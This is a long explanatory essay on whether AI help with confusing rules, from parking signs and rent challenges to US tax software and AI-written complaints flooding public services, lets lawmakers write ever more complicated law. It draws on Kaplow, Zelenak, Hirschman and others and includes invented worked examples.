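# AI as a crutch that lets institutions stay incomprehensible to the people they govern

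## What is the worry about AI and incomprehensible rules?

Modern states govern through written rules such as tax codes, conditions for benefits, parking restrictions and planning law. Many of the people bound by these rules cannot understand them. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can explain what the rules mean in a person's own case. Some writers expect this to make institutions easier to understand and challenge. Others fear that once everyone can use AI to cope with confusing rules, officials won't bother to write clearer ones, and citizens will be governed by rules that only machines can understand.

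A question about parking signs illustrates both sides of the issue. In the fall of 2023, OpenAI began rolling out a version of GPT-4 that could interpret pictures. One early user gave it a photograph of a pole with several parking signs, typed in the day and time, and asked, "Can I park here?" According to *GPT-4 Opens Its Eyes*, a roundup of such experiments, the model correctly answered, "You can park here for one hour starting at 4PM."

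Other people have used AI to gain more than a parking space. A London tenant known only as David faced a rent increase of £17.92 a month, a little under $24, which few people would hire a lawyer to fight. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Tenant Uses AI to Beat Down His Landlord in Court* that David looked up rents for similar flats, had an AI model draft a challenge under the new Renters' Rights Act, and went to a tribunal. The tribunal rejected the increase and cut his rent by about $279 a month. Citizens Union's *Making Government Readable* describes a hypothetical delivery worker in New York who asks City Hall about new e-bike rules and gets an immediate answer in their own language.

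Models are good at helping people deal with large organizations because they were trained on the web, which is full of advice on the subject. Ftrain's *AI Is a Power Tool for Bureaucracy Freaks* gives the example of a llama farmer who asks a model about taxes. The model mocks up a Schedule F, the US form for farm income, including stud fees. The farmer shouldn't send it to the tax authority, but will understand the form when they see their accountant.

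In the blog post *Parking signs and possible futures for LLMs in government* (2024), the government technology contractor Ad Hoc warns that if every driver has a chatbot to interpret parking signs, governments may not bother to rewrite them clearly. One stretch of curb may fall under a county, a city, a transportation district and a school district. Getting them all to agree on a single clear sign is harder than adding another sign to the pole. The post names no government that has relied on chatbots instead of rewriting its signs.

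Drivers without chatbots have sometimes forced cities to change confusing parking signs. Culver City, California, once put up a stack of signs about 15 feet tall outside an elementary school, partly to explain a new drop-off procedure. LAist's *These Outrageous Parking Signs In Culver City Will Make Your Jaw Drop* joined in the public ridicule, and in less than 24 hours the city had removed half the stack. The mayor, Meghan Sahli-Wells, admitted that the signs were "just confusing," but said the ones removed were always meant to be temporary. Most of the rules remained, and Jalopnik's *Most Ridiculous Parking Sign Ever Has Been Cut In Half, Still Ridiculous* counted around 20 still in force. Los Angeles tried something more lasting in 2015, when it began testing easy-to-read signs in a grid format. Los Angeles City Council District 2's *A New Look for the City's Parking Signs* (2015) cites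 the aggravation of drivers faced with stacked signs. The worry is that if chatbots spare drivers that aggravation, the city will have less reason to make its signs easier to read.

### The five links

Spelled out, this is a chain of cause and effect:

1. AI lowers the cost of coping with a complicated rule.
2. Fewer people complain about it.
3. Rule-makers lose a reason to simplify.
4. Rules grow.
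5. People come to need the AI.

Any link in this chain can fail even if the others hold. If each link had an 80% chance of holding, independent of the others, the whole chain would have about a one in three chance of holding.

Incomprehensible rules remain hard to deal with for people who have no AI or whose AI gets the answer wrong. Ad Hoc expects people with more money, education and digital skill to have better access to the tools. AI can also create new delays. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) points out that many public services are rationed by the effort it takes to use them. For example, fewer people object to a planning application or ask for official records because doing so takes time and expertise. When AI removes that effort, the office handling the requests may slow down, collapse or find new ways to ration, and people may lose the time they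 saved on the form to a longer wait.

The same piece from mySociety, a British civic technology group, points out that a chatbot can offer, unprompted, to draft a complaint, which is a reason to doubt that people will stop objecting. The journalist Martin Rosenbaum has found that cases are rising across public-sector complaints bodies, though nobody has established how much of the rise comes from AI. But more complaints may not put more pressure on institutions, because an official who receives a thousand objections learns less from the number if each took a few seconds to write. Contesting one parking ticket is also different from demanding a clearer sign.

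Rule-makers may also have reasons to simplify that do not depend on complaints. In *The Government Doesn't Have the Roofing Permit AI*, the blogger ibercovich, who has been working with an Oregon county, argues that governments make procedures complex partly to hold down demand, because openly charging people more would look bad. Once applicants can use AI to fill in a long form, its length no longer deters them, and there is no point in keeping it long. AI would then encourage simpler rules, but only where somebody wanted the complexity. Nobody wanted it on the parking pole, where signs built up because adding one was cheap, as it still is.

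In *After automation*, Lavingia expects AI to let institutions reform without a crisis forcing them to. The US tax authority, the IRS, improved its phone service only after Senate hearings in 1998 aired taxpayers' horror stories. Lavingia blames the delay on the labor reform requires, thousands of hours of paperwork across a dozen layers of management, and expects AI to do enough of it to make a crisis unnecessary. Reform would then take less work, but somebody in the institution would still have to want it.

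AI can make the body of rules larger or smaller. Schneier on Security's *AI Will Write Complex Laws* argues that lobbyists, courts and a divided government are already pushing Congress toward more detailed statutes, and that AI can supply them. Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers have scanned 500 million words of state law for reporting requirements and are giving governments a tool to remove them.

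The last link, people's dependence on AI, could come true even if the middle of the chain is wrong. Culver City's pole reached 15 feet without AI. If rules pile up for unrelated reasons and people turn to AI to cope, they end up just as dependent, but AI did not cause the problem and taking it away would only hurt them. Rules getting longer while more people use AI is therefore weak evidence for the worry. Stronger evidence would show that rule-makers behaved differently because the public had help. US tax software is the obvious place to look, since it has done people's calculations for decades.

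### Four ways a rule can be hard

How much a helper takes away depends on what made the rule hard to begin with.

Sometimes rules are hard to understand because of their wording. They may use jargon, acronyms or half-page sentences, or be written in a language the reader does not speak. AI handles this well. It can put a passage into plain words, and the reader can compare those words with the original and ask about anything that seems to be missing. AI comes closer to removing this difficulty than any of the others, but only for the person who asks, since the original text stays the same for everyone else.

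Other rules are clear but take a lot of arithmetic. Tax scholars call this computational complexity, the amount of calculation a rule demands once the facts are known. A typical example is a phase-out, a tax benefit that shrinks as income rises. A program does all of this arithmetic but also hides it, so a taxpayer who sees only the final figure may never notice that a raise cost them part of the benefit.

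Other rules make sense only in combination. Each sign on a pole may be readable by itself, with one for the tow-away zone, one for permit holders and one for the school's valet program, but the driver has to work out which applies at four o'clock on a Tuesday. A chatbot can do that, but its answer covers only one car at one time. The signs stay just as confusing, and a driver who sees only the answer can't tell that two of the rules conflict, or that one is left over from a scheme that ended years ago.

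Uncertainty about what officials will do is the hardest problem to fix. The Los Angeles Times' *Signs, Signs, Everywhere Signs* quotes a meter reader with 15 years in the job who had to read some signs at least twice before deciding whether to write a ticket. If the person who writes the tickets isn't sure, even a perfect reading of the sign can't tell drivers whether they will get one. A model with access to past decisions might give useful odds, but one that replies with a short, definite answer hides the doubt, which is worse than leaving it visible.

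David's rent case was uncertain in this way because the outcome depended on what a tribunal would think the flat was worth. Wilkins notes that under the old law a challenge could end in a higher rent, and that landlords could legally retaliate afterward. The AI helped David argue his case, but a change in the law had made it safe for him to bring it.

### Why it matters that people can read the law

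It is fair to ask why anyone needs to understand a rule if a machine gives the right answer. Political and legal thinkers had several reasons long before chatbots existed.

James Madison raised the worry about incomprehensible laws in Federalist No. 62, a 1788 essay defending the proposed US Senate. (Some editions leave open whether Madison or Alexander Hamilton wrote it.) Madison mainly objected to laws that keep changing. In the passage that Liberty Fund's *James Madison on the mischievous effects of mutable government in The Federalist* reprints, he argues that choosing your own lawmakers does you little good if the laws are "so voluminous that they cannot be read," are too incoherent to understand, or change so often that nobody can guess what tomorrow's will be. Critics of long bills still quote these lines. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *If the laws be so voluminous that they cannot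 be read* applied them to the health care bills then before Congress.

Madison also complained that unstable law favors the wealthy few who can afford to follow every change. AI might help a good deal with that by giving ordinary people something like the clerk that rich people have always had. It does less to address his point about elections, because a voter who gets correct answers about what to do but never sees how the rule works still has little basis for judging the people who wrote it.

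The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) wanted people to have fair warning of what the law required. He spent decades drafting legal codes that people could consult before they acted, and he despised the common law, which judges built up case by case. In *Truth versus Ashhurst* he compared this to the way a man trains a dog, by waiting until it does something wrong and then beating it. A chatbot that explains a rule in advance partly answers that complaint. Bentham also accused lawyers of profiting from obscurity, and the same suspicion can apply to anyone who sells help with difficult rules, including software companies.

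In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller listed clarity as one of eight requirements for law. He told a story about a king named Rex who tries to reform the law and fails in eight different ways. One of Rex's attempts is a code so obscure that neither citizens nor trained lawyers can understand a sentence of it. Fuller thought that a country had no legal system at all if it totally failed to meet any one of the eight requirements. The problem with the meter reader falls under another requirement, that officials follow the rules as announced.

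Fuller argued that laws are worth publishing even if only one person in a hundred reads them, because other people copy those who know the law and because published law is open to criticism. Most people didn't read the tax code before AI either, so little is lost if they don't read it now. It would matter much more if Fuller's one in a hundred stopped reading: the accountant, the local reporter, and the neighbor who brings a marked-up copy of the ordinance to council meetings.

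### Legibility, turned around

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott described how governments made their populations legible, meaning visible and simple enough to administer. They imposed permanent surnames, mapped landholdings and standardized weights and measures, and could then tax and conscript people they had barely been able to count. More generally, something is legible to the extent that an outsider can see and understand how it works. The worry about AI applies Scott's idea in the other direction, to how well citizens can see and understand the institutions that govern them.

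In that reversed sense, a person can get through a rule without understanding it. A chatbot is an intermediary, meaning a person, firm or program that deals with an institution on someone's behalf. The driver at the parking pole got a correct answer from one, but the city became no easier to understand. Some writers on AI risk see this as part of a larger fear, gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state.

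Systems that people can't understand could keep them from protesting long before AI. An essay on AI and bureaucracy from the Knight First Amendment Institute retells an episode from William Cronon's history of Chicago. In the nineteenth century, the grain trade sorted wheat into broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners learned to mix just enough good grain into poor grain to raise the whole lot to a higher-priced grade. Farmers believed they were being robbed, but they struggled to organize against a technical-looking system when they could not easily explain how it cheated them.

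This is a problem for the second link in the chain, the assumption that people who cannot cope with a rule will complain about it effectively. The farmers were angry enough to complain, but they lacked an explanation, and a chatbot that could describe how grades were mixed might have helped them more than another petition. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay is less hopeful about AI itself. It predicts that citizens and interest groups will struggle in much the same way to describe what AI is doing to them, because the models also simplify, and it is very hard to tell what they have left out.

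## What keeps rules simple, and what happens when help gets cheap?

Rules become complicated partly because cases differ and lawmakers want to treat them differently. A single speed limit would be easy to remember, but it would suit few roads. If AI makes complicated rules easier to follow, lawmakers might reasonably write more detailed ones. They might also add detail that helps only themselves or a lobby, because fewer people would complain about it. AI might instead make complaining so easy that officials have to clarify rules they used to leave alone.

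### The case for more detail

In *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules* (1995), Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor, weighs the benefits of detailed rules against their drawbacks. A detailed rule can separate harmful acts from harmless ones, which gives better control over behavior. But it is harder for people to understand and for courts to apply, and some people won't bother to learn it.

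Kaplow's *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), a less technical account of the model, uses pollution as an example. A single penalty for all pollutants, equal to the average harm they do, is too low for the most dangerous chemicals, so factories release too much of them. It is also too high for the mild ones, so factories give up activities that do hardly any damage. Separate penalties correct both errors, but only if factory owners find out which penalty applies to them.

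Only owners with a moderate amount to gain from releasing a chemical look up the rule and act on what they find. Those with little to gain don't release it, and those with a lot to gain release it without checking the rule.

An invented example shows why the cost of looking things up matters. Suppose a chemical is equally likely to be harmless, with no penalty for releasing it, or harmful, with a $100 penalty, and finding out which costs $10. An owner who releases it without checking faces an average penalty of $50. An owner who checks pays $10 and releases the chemical only if it is harmless. Checking is the better choice for anyone who would gain between $20 and $80 from the release. If checking costs only $2, that range widens to between $4 and $96. More owners then act on the distinction between harmless and harmful chemicals, so including it in the law does more good.

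Kaplow's general result is that detail is worth more when information is cheap and when the harm people do varies a lot from one person to the next. By this reasoning, if AI leads lawmakers to write longer rules, the longer rules may be better ones. (AI would have to lower the right cost, though. A chatbot can explain what the law says about a chemical but can't tell the owner what is in the pipe.)

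The model also implies that some obvious ways of measuring whether rules are too complicated can mislead. Kaplow gives the example of detailed rules about which roads trucks may use to carry hazardous materials. Most drivers never carry them and can ignore the rules, while the few companies that carry them every week put a lot of effort into learning the details. That effort is worthwhile if it keeps explosives out of tunnels. Little effort spent learning a complicated rule could be a worse sign, because it may mean that nobody is reading it.

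Kaplow's argument applies only partly to tax and benefits, because the model mainly concerns rules that steer behavior, such as pollution and safety law. Detail in a tax code usually has other purposes, such as sharing the burden fairly, and some taxpayers learn the details only to fill in the form correctly, without changing what they do. Kaplow points out that a precise decision about welfare benefits can be valuable even if applicants never learn the rules, because it determines who gets the money. Someone also has to check the facts behind every distinction, and if that is expensive for the state, a detailed rule may not be worth having even when everyone understands it.

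Casey and Niblett take the case for detail much further in *The Death of Rules and Standards*. They imagine lawmakers setting a complicated goal and machines translating it into a vast catalog of simple commands, called micro-directives, with one for every situation. The driver at the parking pole would see only "you can park here for one hour," however long the rules behind that answer were. People could obey the commands without reading the catalog, but they would have to read it to find out whether it was fair.

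In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Ohm (2025), a law professor at Georgetown, applies similar reasoning to business regulation. Ohm goes through the European Union's novel-length AI Act and concludes that AI could do all or part of every compliance task in it. Ohm expects critics of new regulations to lose their long-standing objection that compliance is expensive. The prediction covers paperwork and analysis, but not the cost to a company of changing its products or giving up a profitable practice.

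Ohm supports more regulation of AI companies but warns that lawmakers who know machines will handle compliance may write laws "beyond human comprehension." Ohm urges them to keep rules on a human scale anyway, but doesn't explain what would make them do so once compliance costs are no longer an objection.

A court case that Ohm describes shows how a reader's AI can relax a writer's duty to be clear. German copyright law lets website owners opt out of data mining of their material, but only in a "machine readable" way. Many people took this to mean a short file in a standard format that any program can follow. A trial court in Hamburg reasoned that ordinary terms of service, written in prose for humans, could also count, because language models can now find and interpret them. The owners hadn't provided a standard file, and on this reasoning they didn't need to. Their terms were a private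 notice, not a law, but a government could make the same argument about a confusing form.

O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, suggest writing the connection into law. Under an "automatability trigger", a regulation would take effect only once AI had brought the cost of complying below a set level. They expect more costs to remain after automation than Ohm does. Their proposal would still make rules grow as help gets cheaper, as the worry about AI predicts. But lawmakers would have to decide openly, in advance, how much cost was acceptable, unlike a city that adds one sign after another because no one has phoned to object.

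### When the rule-maker doesn't bear the cost

Kaplow's model identifies the rules that would be best for society as a whole, but real lawmakers may have other aims. Another paper, *The Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules*, argues that simple, traditional rules often settle private disputes better than expert administration does. One reason it gives is that officials' motives and abilities are "not above suspicion."

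A legislator who adds a tax credit for a local industry earns the industry's gratitude and perhaps a donation to the next campaign. The credit also adds a worksheet and a page of instructions for everyone who might qualify. The legislator doesn't have to do that extra work, so it matters to them only if it leads to angry letters, bad press or lost votes. The tax scholar Lawrence Zelenak calls the resulting limit on how complicated lawmakers dare to make a rule the complexity constraint.

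In this political version, cheap help can do harm. If the legislator learns how burdensome a rule is only from people's irritation, software that relieves the irritation also removes the warning, whether or not the rule's detail was worth having. The harm can be greater if officials profit from the difficulty. In Anders Fredriksson's economic model of intermediaries, corrupt officials create more red tape (procedures that take effort without serving the rule's purpose) once people can pay someone to get them through it.

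Nobody has to be corrupt for the argument to work, however. The signs on the parking pole piled up without anyone intending it.

### Who stops complaining first

Pressure on an institution depends on who complains as well as how many people do. The economist Albert Hirschman explored this in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which describes two responses to an organization that is getting worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or complain and press for change, which he called voice.

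Hirschman became interested in the subject because the Nigerian railways stayed bad even though trucks were competing with them for freight. The government covered the railways' losses, so managers had little reason to worry about losing customers. The customers who cared most about good service, and who would have made the most trouble, had switched to trucks, which left the managers under less pressure to improve.

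Public schools can have the same problem. The parents who would organize a campaign against a failing school may be the ones who can afford private school, and officials may welcome the drop in complaints when those parents leave. Families who can't afford to leave then have to campaign without their help.

AI can spare people much of the trouble of dealing with the tax system or the benefits office, even though they can't leave either. A lawyer or a school governor who has a chatbot explain a baffling letter in thirty seconds may never get annoyed enough to complain. If confident, well-connected people get good help first, those without it lose their most useful allies. The letter stays baffling, and the remaining complaints come from people officials find easier to ignore.

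This comparison has weak points. A merchant who switches to trucks no longer cares whether the trains run, but a taxpayer with a chatbot still pays the tax. They may stop complaining that the form is confusing and still be furious about the bill. The chatbot may even make them angrier by explaining which rule cost them money. Hirschman's framework also can't predict how much complaints would fall because, as critics have long pointed out, he never formally modeled how the difficulty of exit and voice affects an organization's response.

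Hirschman later found a case where exit and voice grew together, although he had described them as a hydraulic system in which more exit leaves less pressure for voice. In East Germany in 1989, mass emigration encouraged those who stayed to protest, and the regime fell. Similarly, though more mildly, a benefits office might be embarrassed if everyone knew that people needed a chatbot to understand its letters.

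The order in which people get help also matters a lot. Private schools reach the rich first because they charge fees, whereas a basic chatbot is free and can answer in dozens of languages. If recent immigrants and people who struggle with reading took up AI as quickly as lawyers did, AI could bring in new complainers as the old ones stopped complaining.

### When complaining gets cheap too

AI also makes it easier to challenge a rule, since a chatbot that explains the rule can draft an objection to it. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) describes the burdens people face when they deal with government, including learning the rules, completing the paperwork and coping with the stress. AI can reduce each of these burdens, whether the person wants to obey a decision or fight it.

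People speak up more when it takes less effort. Schmitz and colleagues cite a Boston app for requesting city services that raised the number of reports by 33%, long before AI chatbots were widely available.

They searched for surges in demand on government services in 12 countries to find out whether AI was having a similar effect. They looked at 2,288 services and kept 84 cases in which officials or another credible source had blamed AI for the change. Requests had become longer or more complicated in 90% of these cases and more numerous in 60%. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, attributed most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to claims written with AI. Some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages.

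The researchers acknowledge that the collection doesn't prove AI caused the surges. Some began before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and the collection includes only cases where somebody had already blamed AI. But officials running very different services in many countries have independently reported the same thing. In Britain, complaints to the housing ombudsman rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025, according to the Ukrainian news report *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* (Сизов, 2026).

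All this counts against the claim that AI makes people stop complaining, and it suggests a way AI could push institutions toward clearer rules. Citizens used to bear most of the burden of a badly written rule, because they had to puzzle it out or give up. Once they can appeal with almost no effort, the rule produces a steady stream of disputes that officials may be legally required to answer. Handling those disputes costs the institution money, and rewriting the rule could be the cheapest way to reduce them. Officials could decide to do that even if they didn't care about the people who complain.

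For now, most of the extra demand comes from people pursuing their own cases. About three-quarters of the surges that Schmitz and colleagues found were in public and judicial services, such as courts and benefits offices. The other 27% were in channels such as public consultations and requests for official records, where people can more easily challenge a policy or find out how it works. Still, a government can learn where its law is unclear by looking for patterns across many similar cases.

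Governments have mostly tried to cope with the volume. Officials introduced their own AI tools in 21 of the 84 cases, for example to analyze large numbers of public comments. In 14 cases they made submissions harder, as when Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from a consultation. They redesigned the service in 13 cases, but only in small ways, such as adding a tool to check whether a case number was real. Schmitz and colleagues found no broad structural reform. They explain that fees and limits are quick to introduce, while a proper redesign can take years and often needs new legislation.

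British public bodies have responded in much the same way. Local government lawyers say most complaints have grown to ten times their former length, according to 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of Guardian reporting. Some bodies have set word limits or made people use fixed templates, and Wiltshire's council is considering using AI to summarize long emails and draft replies. Ceredigion's county council in Wales has changed its complaints policy to deal with AI-written complaints, according to Wallace's *Ceredigion council issues warning over AI-generated complaints* (2026).

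A word limit can be good for everybody. The UK's information regulator says AI-written requests for records are often so long and repetitive that staff can't tell what the person wants, and a short template would help. Fees are more worrying because they put off poor people most. If other people's AI-written requests lead an institution to charge a fee, someone without AI could have to pay it and still face a confusing process.

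Making benefits easier to claim could also make the rules more complicated. Many governments set benefit budgets on the assumption that some eligible people will never apply. If AI helps those people claim, a government that can't afford to pay everyone may tighten eligibility. An easy way to do that is to add conditions, which would make the form longer for later applicants.

Schmitz is more hopeful, and told the press that the surge is a rare chance to rebuild public services for an age of AI. The main obstacle is that rebuilding takes time, and an office that waits until it is overwhelmed will probably introduce a fee instead.

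### A worked example

A small piece of arithmetic can put these arguments together. It is an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented.

Let *c* be a rule's complexity. Each unit of complexity brings a benefit of 10, so the total benefit is 10*c*. The burden of coping with the rule is *kc*²/2 for each person, where *k* measures how hard they find complexity. Because *c* is squared, each added detail is harder to cope with than the last, as happens when a new rule interacts with all the old ones.

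The best level of complexity, *c*, is where one more unit adds as much burden as benefit. An extra unit adds 10 in benefit and *kc* in burden, so the best *c* is 10/*k*.

Without AI, *k* is 1 and the best *c* is 10. The benefit is 100 and the cost is 50, so a person is 50 better off.

Now suppose AI halves *k*. The best *c* rises to 20, the benefit to 200 and the effort to 100. A person with AI puts in twice as much effort as before and ends up 100 better off, which illustrates Kaplow's case for detail. But a person without AI faces the same rule at the old *k*, so their effort is 200, which cancels the whole benefit.

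In the next case, the benefit goes to the rule-maker or a lobby, while citizens bear the burden. If complaints make the rule-maker feel that burden in full, the calculation is the same and *c* still rises from 10 to 20. The burden on citizens with AI rises from 50 to 100, and they get nothing in return. They are worse off than before AI existed, even though it makes every level of complexity half as hard to deal with. For citizens without AI, the burden rises to 200.

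The outcome is different if there is a limit to how much useful detail a rule can hold. Suppose that detail beyond *c* = 10 benefits no one. The rule then stays as it was, the cost to a person with AI falls from 50 to 25, and a person without AI is no worse off.

| Situation | Complexity | Net result with AI | Net result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, citizens get the benefit | 10 | n/a | 50 |
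| After AI, citizens get the benefit | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| Before AI, a lobby gets the benefit | 10 | n/a | −50 |
| After AI, a lobby gets the benefit | 20 | −100 | −200 |
| After AI, citizens get the benefit but detail beyond 10 is useless | 10 | 75 | 50 |

So whether AI helps people depends heavily on who gains from more detailed rules and whether they eventually stop wanting more detail. Parking rules probably have a limit, since there are only so many hours in a week and so many kinds of vehicle to divide them among. It is harder to see where demand for tax breaks would stop, because every industry would like one and each new break sets a precedent for the next industry.

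In the same example, suppose half the population has AI and the citizens get the benefit. A rule-maker who counts everyone equally works with an average *k* of 0.75 and chooses a complexity of about 13. People without AI are then about 44 better off, slightly less than the 50 they had before. If the rule-maker hears only from people with AI, complexity rises to 20 and people without AI get nothing. Most of their loss comes from losing influence, as Hirschman would have expected.

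AI also makes complaining easier, which pushes complexity down. If the rule-maker gives citizens' costs a weight of *w*, which was 1 in everything above, it chooses a complexity of 10/(*wk*). If AI halves the rule's difficulty, *k*, but also doubles *w* by adding force to people's complaints, complexity stays at 10. Even when a lobby takes the whole benefit, the costs to citizens with AI are then only 25. But if officials respond to the flood of complaints by cutting *w* to half its original value, complexity rises to 40 and the same citizens' costs rise to 400.

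## Did tax software make the US income tax more complicated?

Americans handed the arithmetic of their income tax to computers over about twenty years, long before anyone had a chatbot. Zelenak, in *Complex Tax Legislation in the TurboTax Era* (2010), argues that Congress responded by writing more complicated rules. (TurboTax is a popular brand of tax software.)

Zelenak, a law professor at Duke University, thinks that when people did the calculations by hand, Congress was strongly constrained in how complicated it could make the income tax. People who did their own returns would have resented pages of extra calculations, and people who paid a preparer would have resented the higher bill. Even the preparation firms might have complained, despite the extra business, if they couldn't find enough staff able to do the calculations. Once computers did them, Congress had little to fear from any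 of these groups.

The argument applies only to computational complexity, meaning the arithmetic. Software applies a formula in milliseconds, however long it is, but it helps people much less with finding their receipts.

Small companies began selling tax software in the late 1970s and early 1980s, mostly to paid preparers. Jackson Hewitt, then a small business in Virginia, put all its customers' returns on computers in 1982. H&R Block, the giant of the industry, didn't try software until 1990 and finished switching in 1993. Only 13% of individual returns for 1987 were prepared on a computer. The share was 67% for 1997 and 89% for 2006, when even people who prepared their own returns used software for 71% of them.

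Over the same decades, two devices that require a lot of arithmetic spread through the tax code.

### A second tax calculation

In 1969 Congress created a minimum tax to catch rich people who used deductions and other tax breaks to avoid paying much. Since 1978 it has taken the form of a second calculation, the alternative minimum tax. Taxpayers work out their ordinary tax and then recalculate it under rules that disallow some deductions, exempt a set amount of income and apply separate rates. If the second figure is higher, they pay the difference on top of their ordinary tax.

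Suppose a couple owes $45,000 in ordinary tax, and the second calculation comes to $43,000. Because the second figure is lower, they owe no minimum tax. Congress then cuts their ordinary tax to $40,000 but leaves the minimum tax alone. They now owe the $3,000 difference as minimum tax, so they pay $43,000 in all and get only $2,000 of their $5,000 tax cut.

The numbers are invented, but this happened to millions of people after Congress cut the ordinary income tax in 2001 and 2003 without cutting the minimum tax to match. In 1970, 20,000 people paid the minimum tax. Zelenak puts the number at 1.3 million in 2001 and 4.1 million in 2007. IRS counts in *Individual Income Tax Filing*, a table in the Federal Reserve's FRED database, show 1.3 million in 2000 and 1.1 million in 2001, so the rise after the tax cuts was slightly steeper than Zelenak thought.

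Congress had not set out to catch most of these people. In 2007 the minimum tax hit 47% of taxpayers with incomes between $200,000 and $500,000, but only 37% of those with more than $1 million. By value, about 90% of the tax breaks it disallowed in 2006 were personal exemptions, which families claimed for each member, and deductions for state and local taxes. A family could owe the minimum tax just because it had several children and lived in a high-tax state.

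Many people who owed no alternative minimum tax also had to complete its long form just to find that out, according to *The Alternative Minimum Tax Corrodes Both the Tax System and the Democratic Process*, by the official watchdog for US taxpayers. If they used software, they might never have known the form existed.

### Benefits that shrink as income rises

The other device is the phase-out. An early one came with the earned income tax credit, a subsidy for low-paid workers that Congress created in 1975. Someone who earned $4,000 could get $400. Each further dollar of income cut the credit by ten cents, so it reached zero at $8,000.

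Losing a benefit this way has the same effect as paying a higher tax rate. Zelenak gives the example of a couple in the 25% tax bracket who are thinking of earning an extra $1,000. They expect to keep $750. But at their income the child tax credit is being phased out, and the extra earnings reduce their credit by $50. They keep only $700, so their real tax rate on the extra $1,000 is 30%.

A phase-out can even put middle earners on a higher rate than people who earn more or less than they do. A 1986 law phased out the benefits of a low tax bracket and personal exemptions for people with higher incomes. They paid an effective 33% on each extra dollar while they were losing those benefits, then 28% again once the benefits were gone.

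Phase-outs were rare before the 1980s. Congress added two major ones in 1990, and in 1997 it created the child tax credit, two credits for college costs, a deduction for student loan interest and new kinds of savings account, all with phase-outs. Zelenak cites the taxpayer watchdog's estimate that phase-outs affected more than 70 million of the 138.4 million individual returns for 2006. Some phase-outs came to affect more taxpayers without any new law. For couples, the child credit still began to shrink at $110,000 more than a decade after Congress created it, though prices and pay had gone up.

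Zelenak thinks lawmakers had two motives for phase-outs. In 1990 they reduced long-standing deductions and exemptions for people with high incomes, which raised those people's taxes without raising the official rates. Zelenak calls this cynical, and Congress more or less agreed in 2001, when it voted to repeal both provisions gradually, and in full only for 2010. With most other phase-outs, lawmakers had the more respectable aim of helping families with modest incomes while keeping the cost down.

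Zelenak objects to those as well. Congress could, for instance, give an adoption credit to everyone and recover the cost by raising tax rates on high incomes, so that people could see the rate they were paying. Zelenak acknowledges that this is politically difficult. If lawmakers refuse to raise rates, the choice may be between a credit with a phase-out and no credit at all. A family may be better off with a credit it doesn't fully understand than with none.

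### The black box

Zelenak argues that complexity matters even if computers do all the calculations, because the tax system becomes a black box that produces a bill by a process the taxpayer can't follow. People who don't know roughly how their tax bill was calculated can't judge whether it is fair, or whether other people's bills are. Zelenak writes that "taxation without comprehension" is as hostile to democracy as taxation without representation.

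It also makes planning difficult. A family might buy a house in a town with high property taxes because those taxes are deductible, and then lose the deduction to the minimum tax. Parents might choose a private college because of a tax credit, and then learn that they earn too much to claim it. In both cases the software calculates the tax correctly, but only after the end of the year, when the family has already bought the house or paid the tuition.

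This can defeat the purpose of the rule. Zelenak quotes the economist Austan Goolsbee, who pointed out that people don't respond to incentives they don't understand, even though many of the complicated provisions were meant to influence behavior. Like Kaplow's factory owners, taxpayers have to learn about a distinction before they can act on it, and with tax software they usually learn about it after they've made the decision. A chatbot might do better, because people can ask it about the house before they buy.

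TurboTax keeps a running total of the refund or the amount owed, which gives a very attentive user a limited view of the program's calculations. Zelenak describes the disturbing experience of entering a five-figure deduction for state taxes and watching that total barely move. The user can tell that something has canceled the deduction, but not why.

### Could software make better rules possible?

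Zelenak also looks for good rules that would be impractical without computers, and finds a promising precedent in the tax treatment of loan interest. Lenders once used a shortcut called the Rule of 78s to divide the interest on a loan among the monthly payments. For a one-year loan, they added the numbers from 1 to 12, which gives 78, and assigned 12/78 of the interest to the first month, 11/78 to the second and so on. The IRS allowed this easy but inaccurate method for certain loans.

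In 1982 Hewlett-Packard introduced the HP 12C, a handheld financial calculator that could do the proper calculation. The following year the IRS ruled that the Rule of 78s didn't reflect the true cost of borrowing and barred taxpayers from using it, except for some short consumer loans. The ruling didn't mention the calculator, but Zelenak doubts the timing was a coincidence. If he is right, cheap computing allowed officials to replace a simple but inaccurate rule with a harder, accurate one.

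Economists have generally found that an income tax whose rate changes with every dollar would do only modestly better than one with a few brackets or a single rate. Such a tax is often the best in theory, and software could handle it easily, but taxpayers wouldn't know what rate they faced.

Another idea is to let married couples file jointly or as two single people, whichever results in less tax. The Senate passed such a plan in 1999, but it never became law. Couples would need to prepare three trial returns to compare the options, which would be tedious by hand but easy with software. However, they would also have to decide which income and deductions belonged to which spouse, and software can't do that for them. Zelenak also thinks the plan contradicts the purpose of joint returns, which is to tax couples with the same total income equally, regardless of how much each spouse earns.

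There may be good candidates besides these two weak ones. Still, tax software had been common for more than a decade when Zelenak was writing, and bad rules that it had helped to sustain were much easier to name.

### Did software cause the growth?

The tax historian Joseph Thorndike made a similar case in a 2005 *New York Times* article, excerpted in a blog post from the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group. He describes a "vicious cycle" in which Congress makes taxes more complicated, people turn to preparers and software to cope, and the convenience of that help then protects bad policy "from the wrath of taxpayers".

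In the same post, the author recalls asking a staff member of the House Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax bills, why people would put up with an especially complicated measure the committee had just approved. "Turbo Tax," the staffer replied with a smile. This is the most direct evidence that anyone in Congress was counting on software, but it is one remark by an unnamed person, possibly a joke. It doesn't show that the committee would have dropped the measure if people still did their taxes by hand.

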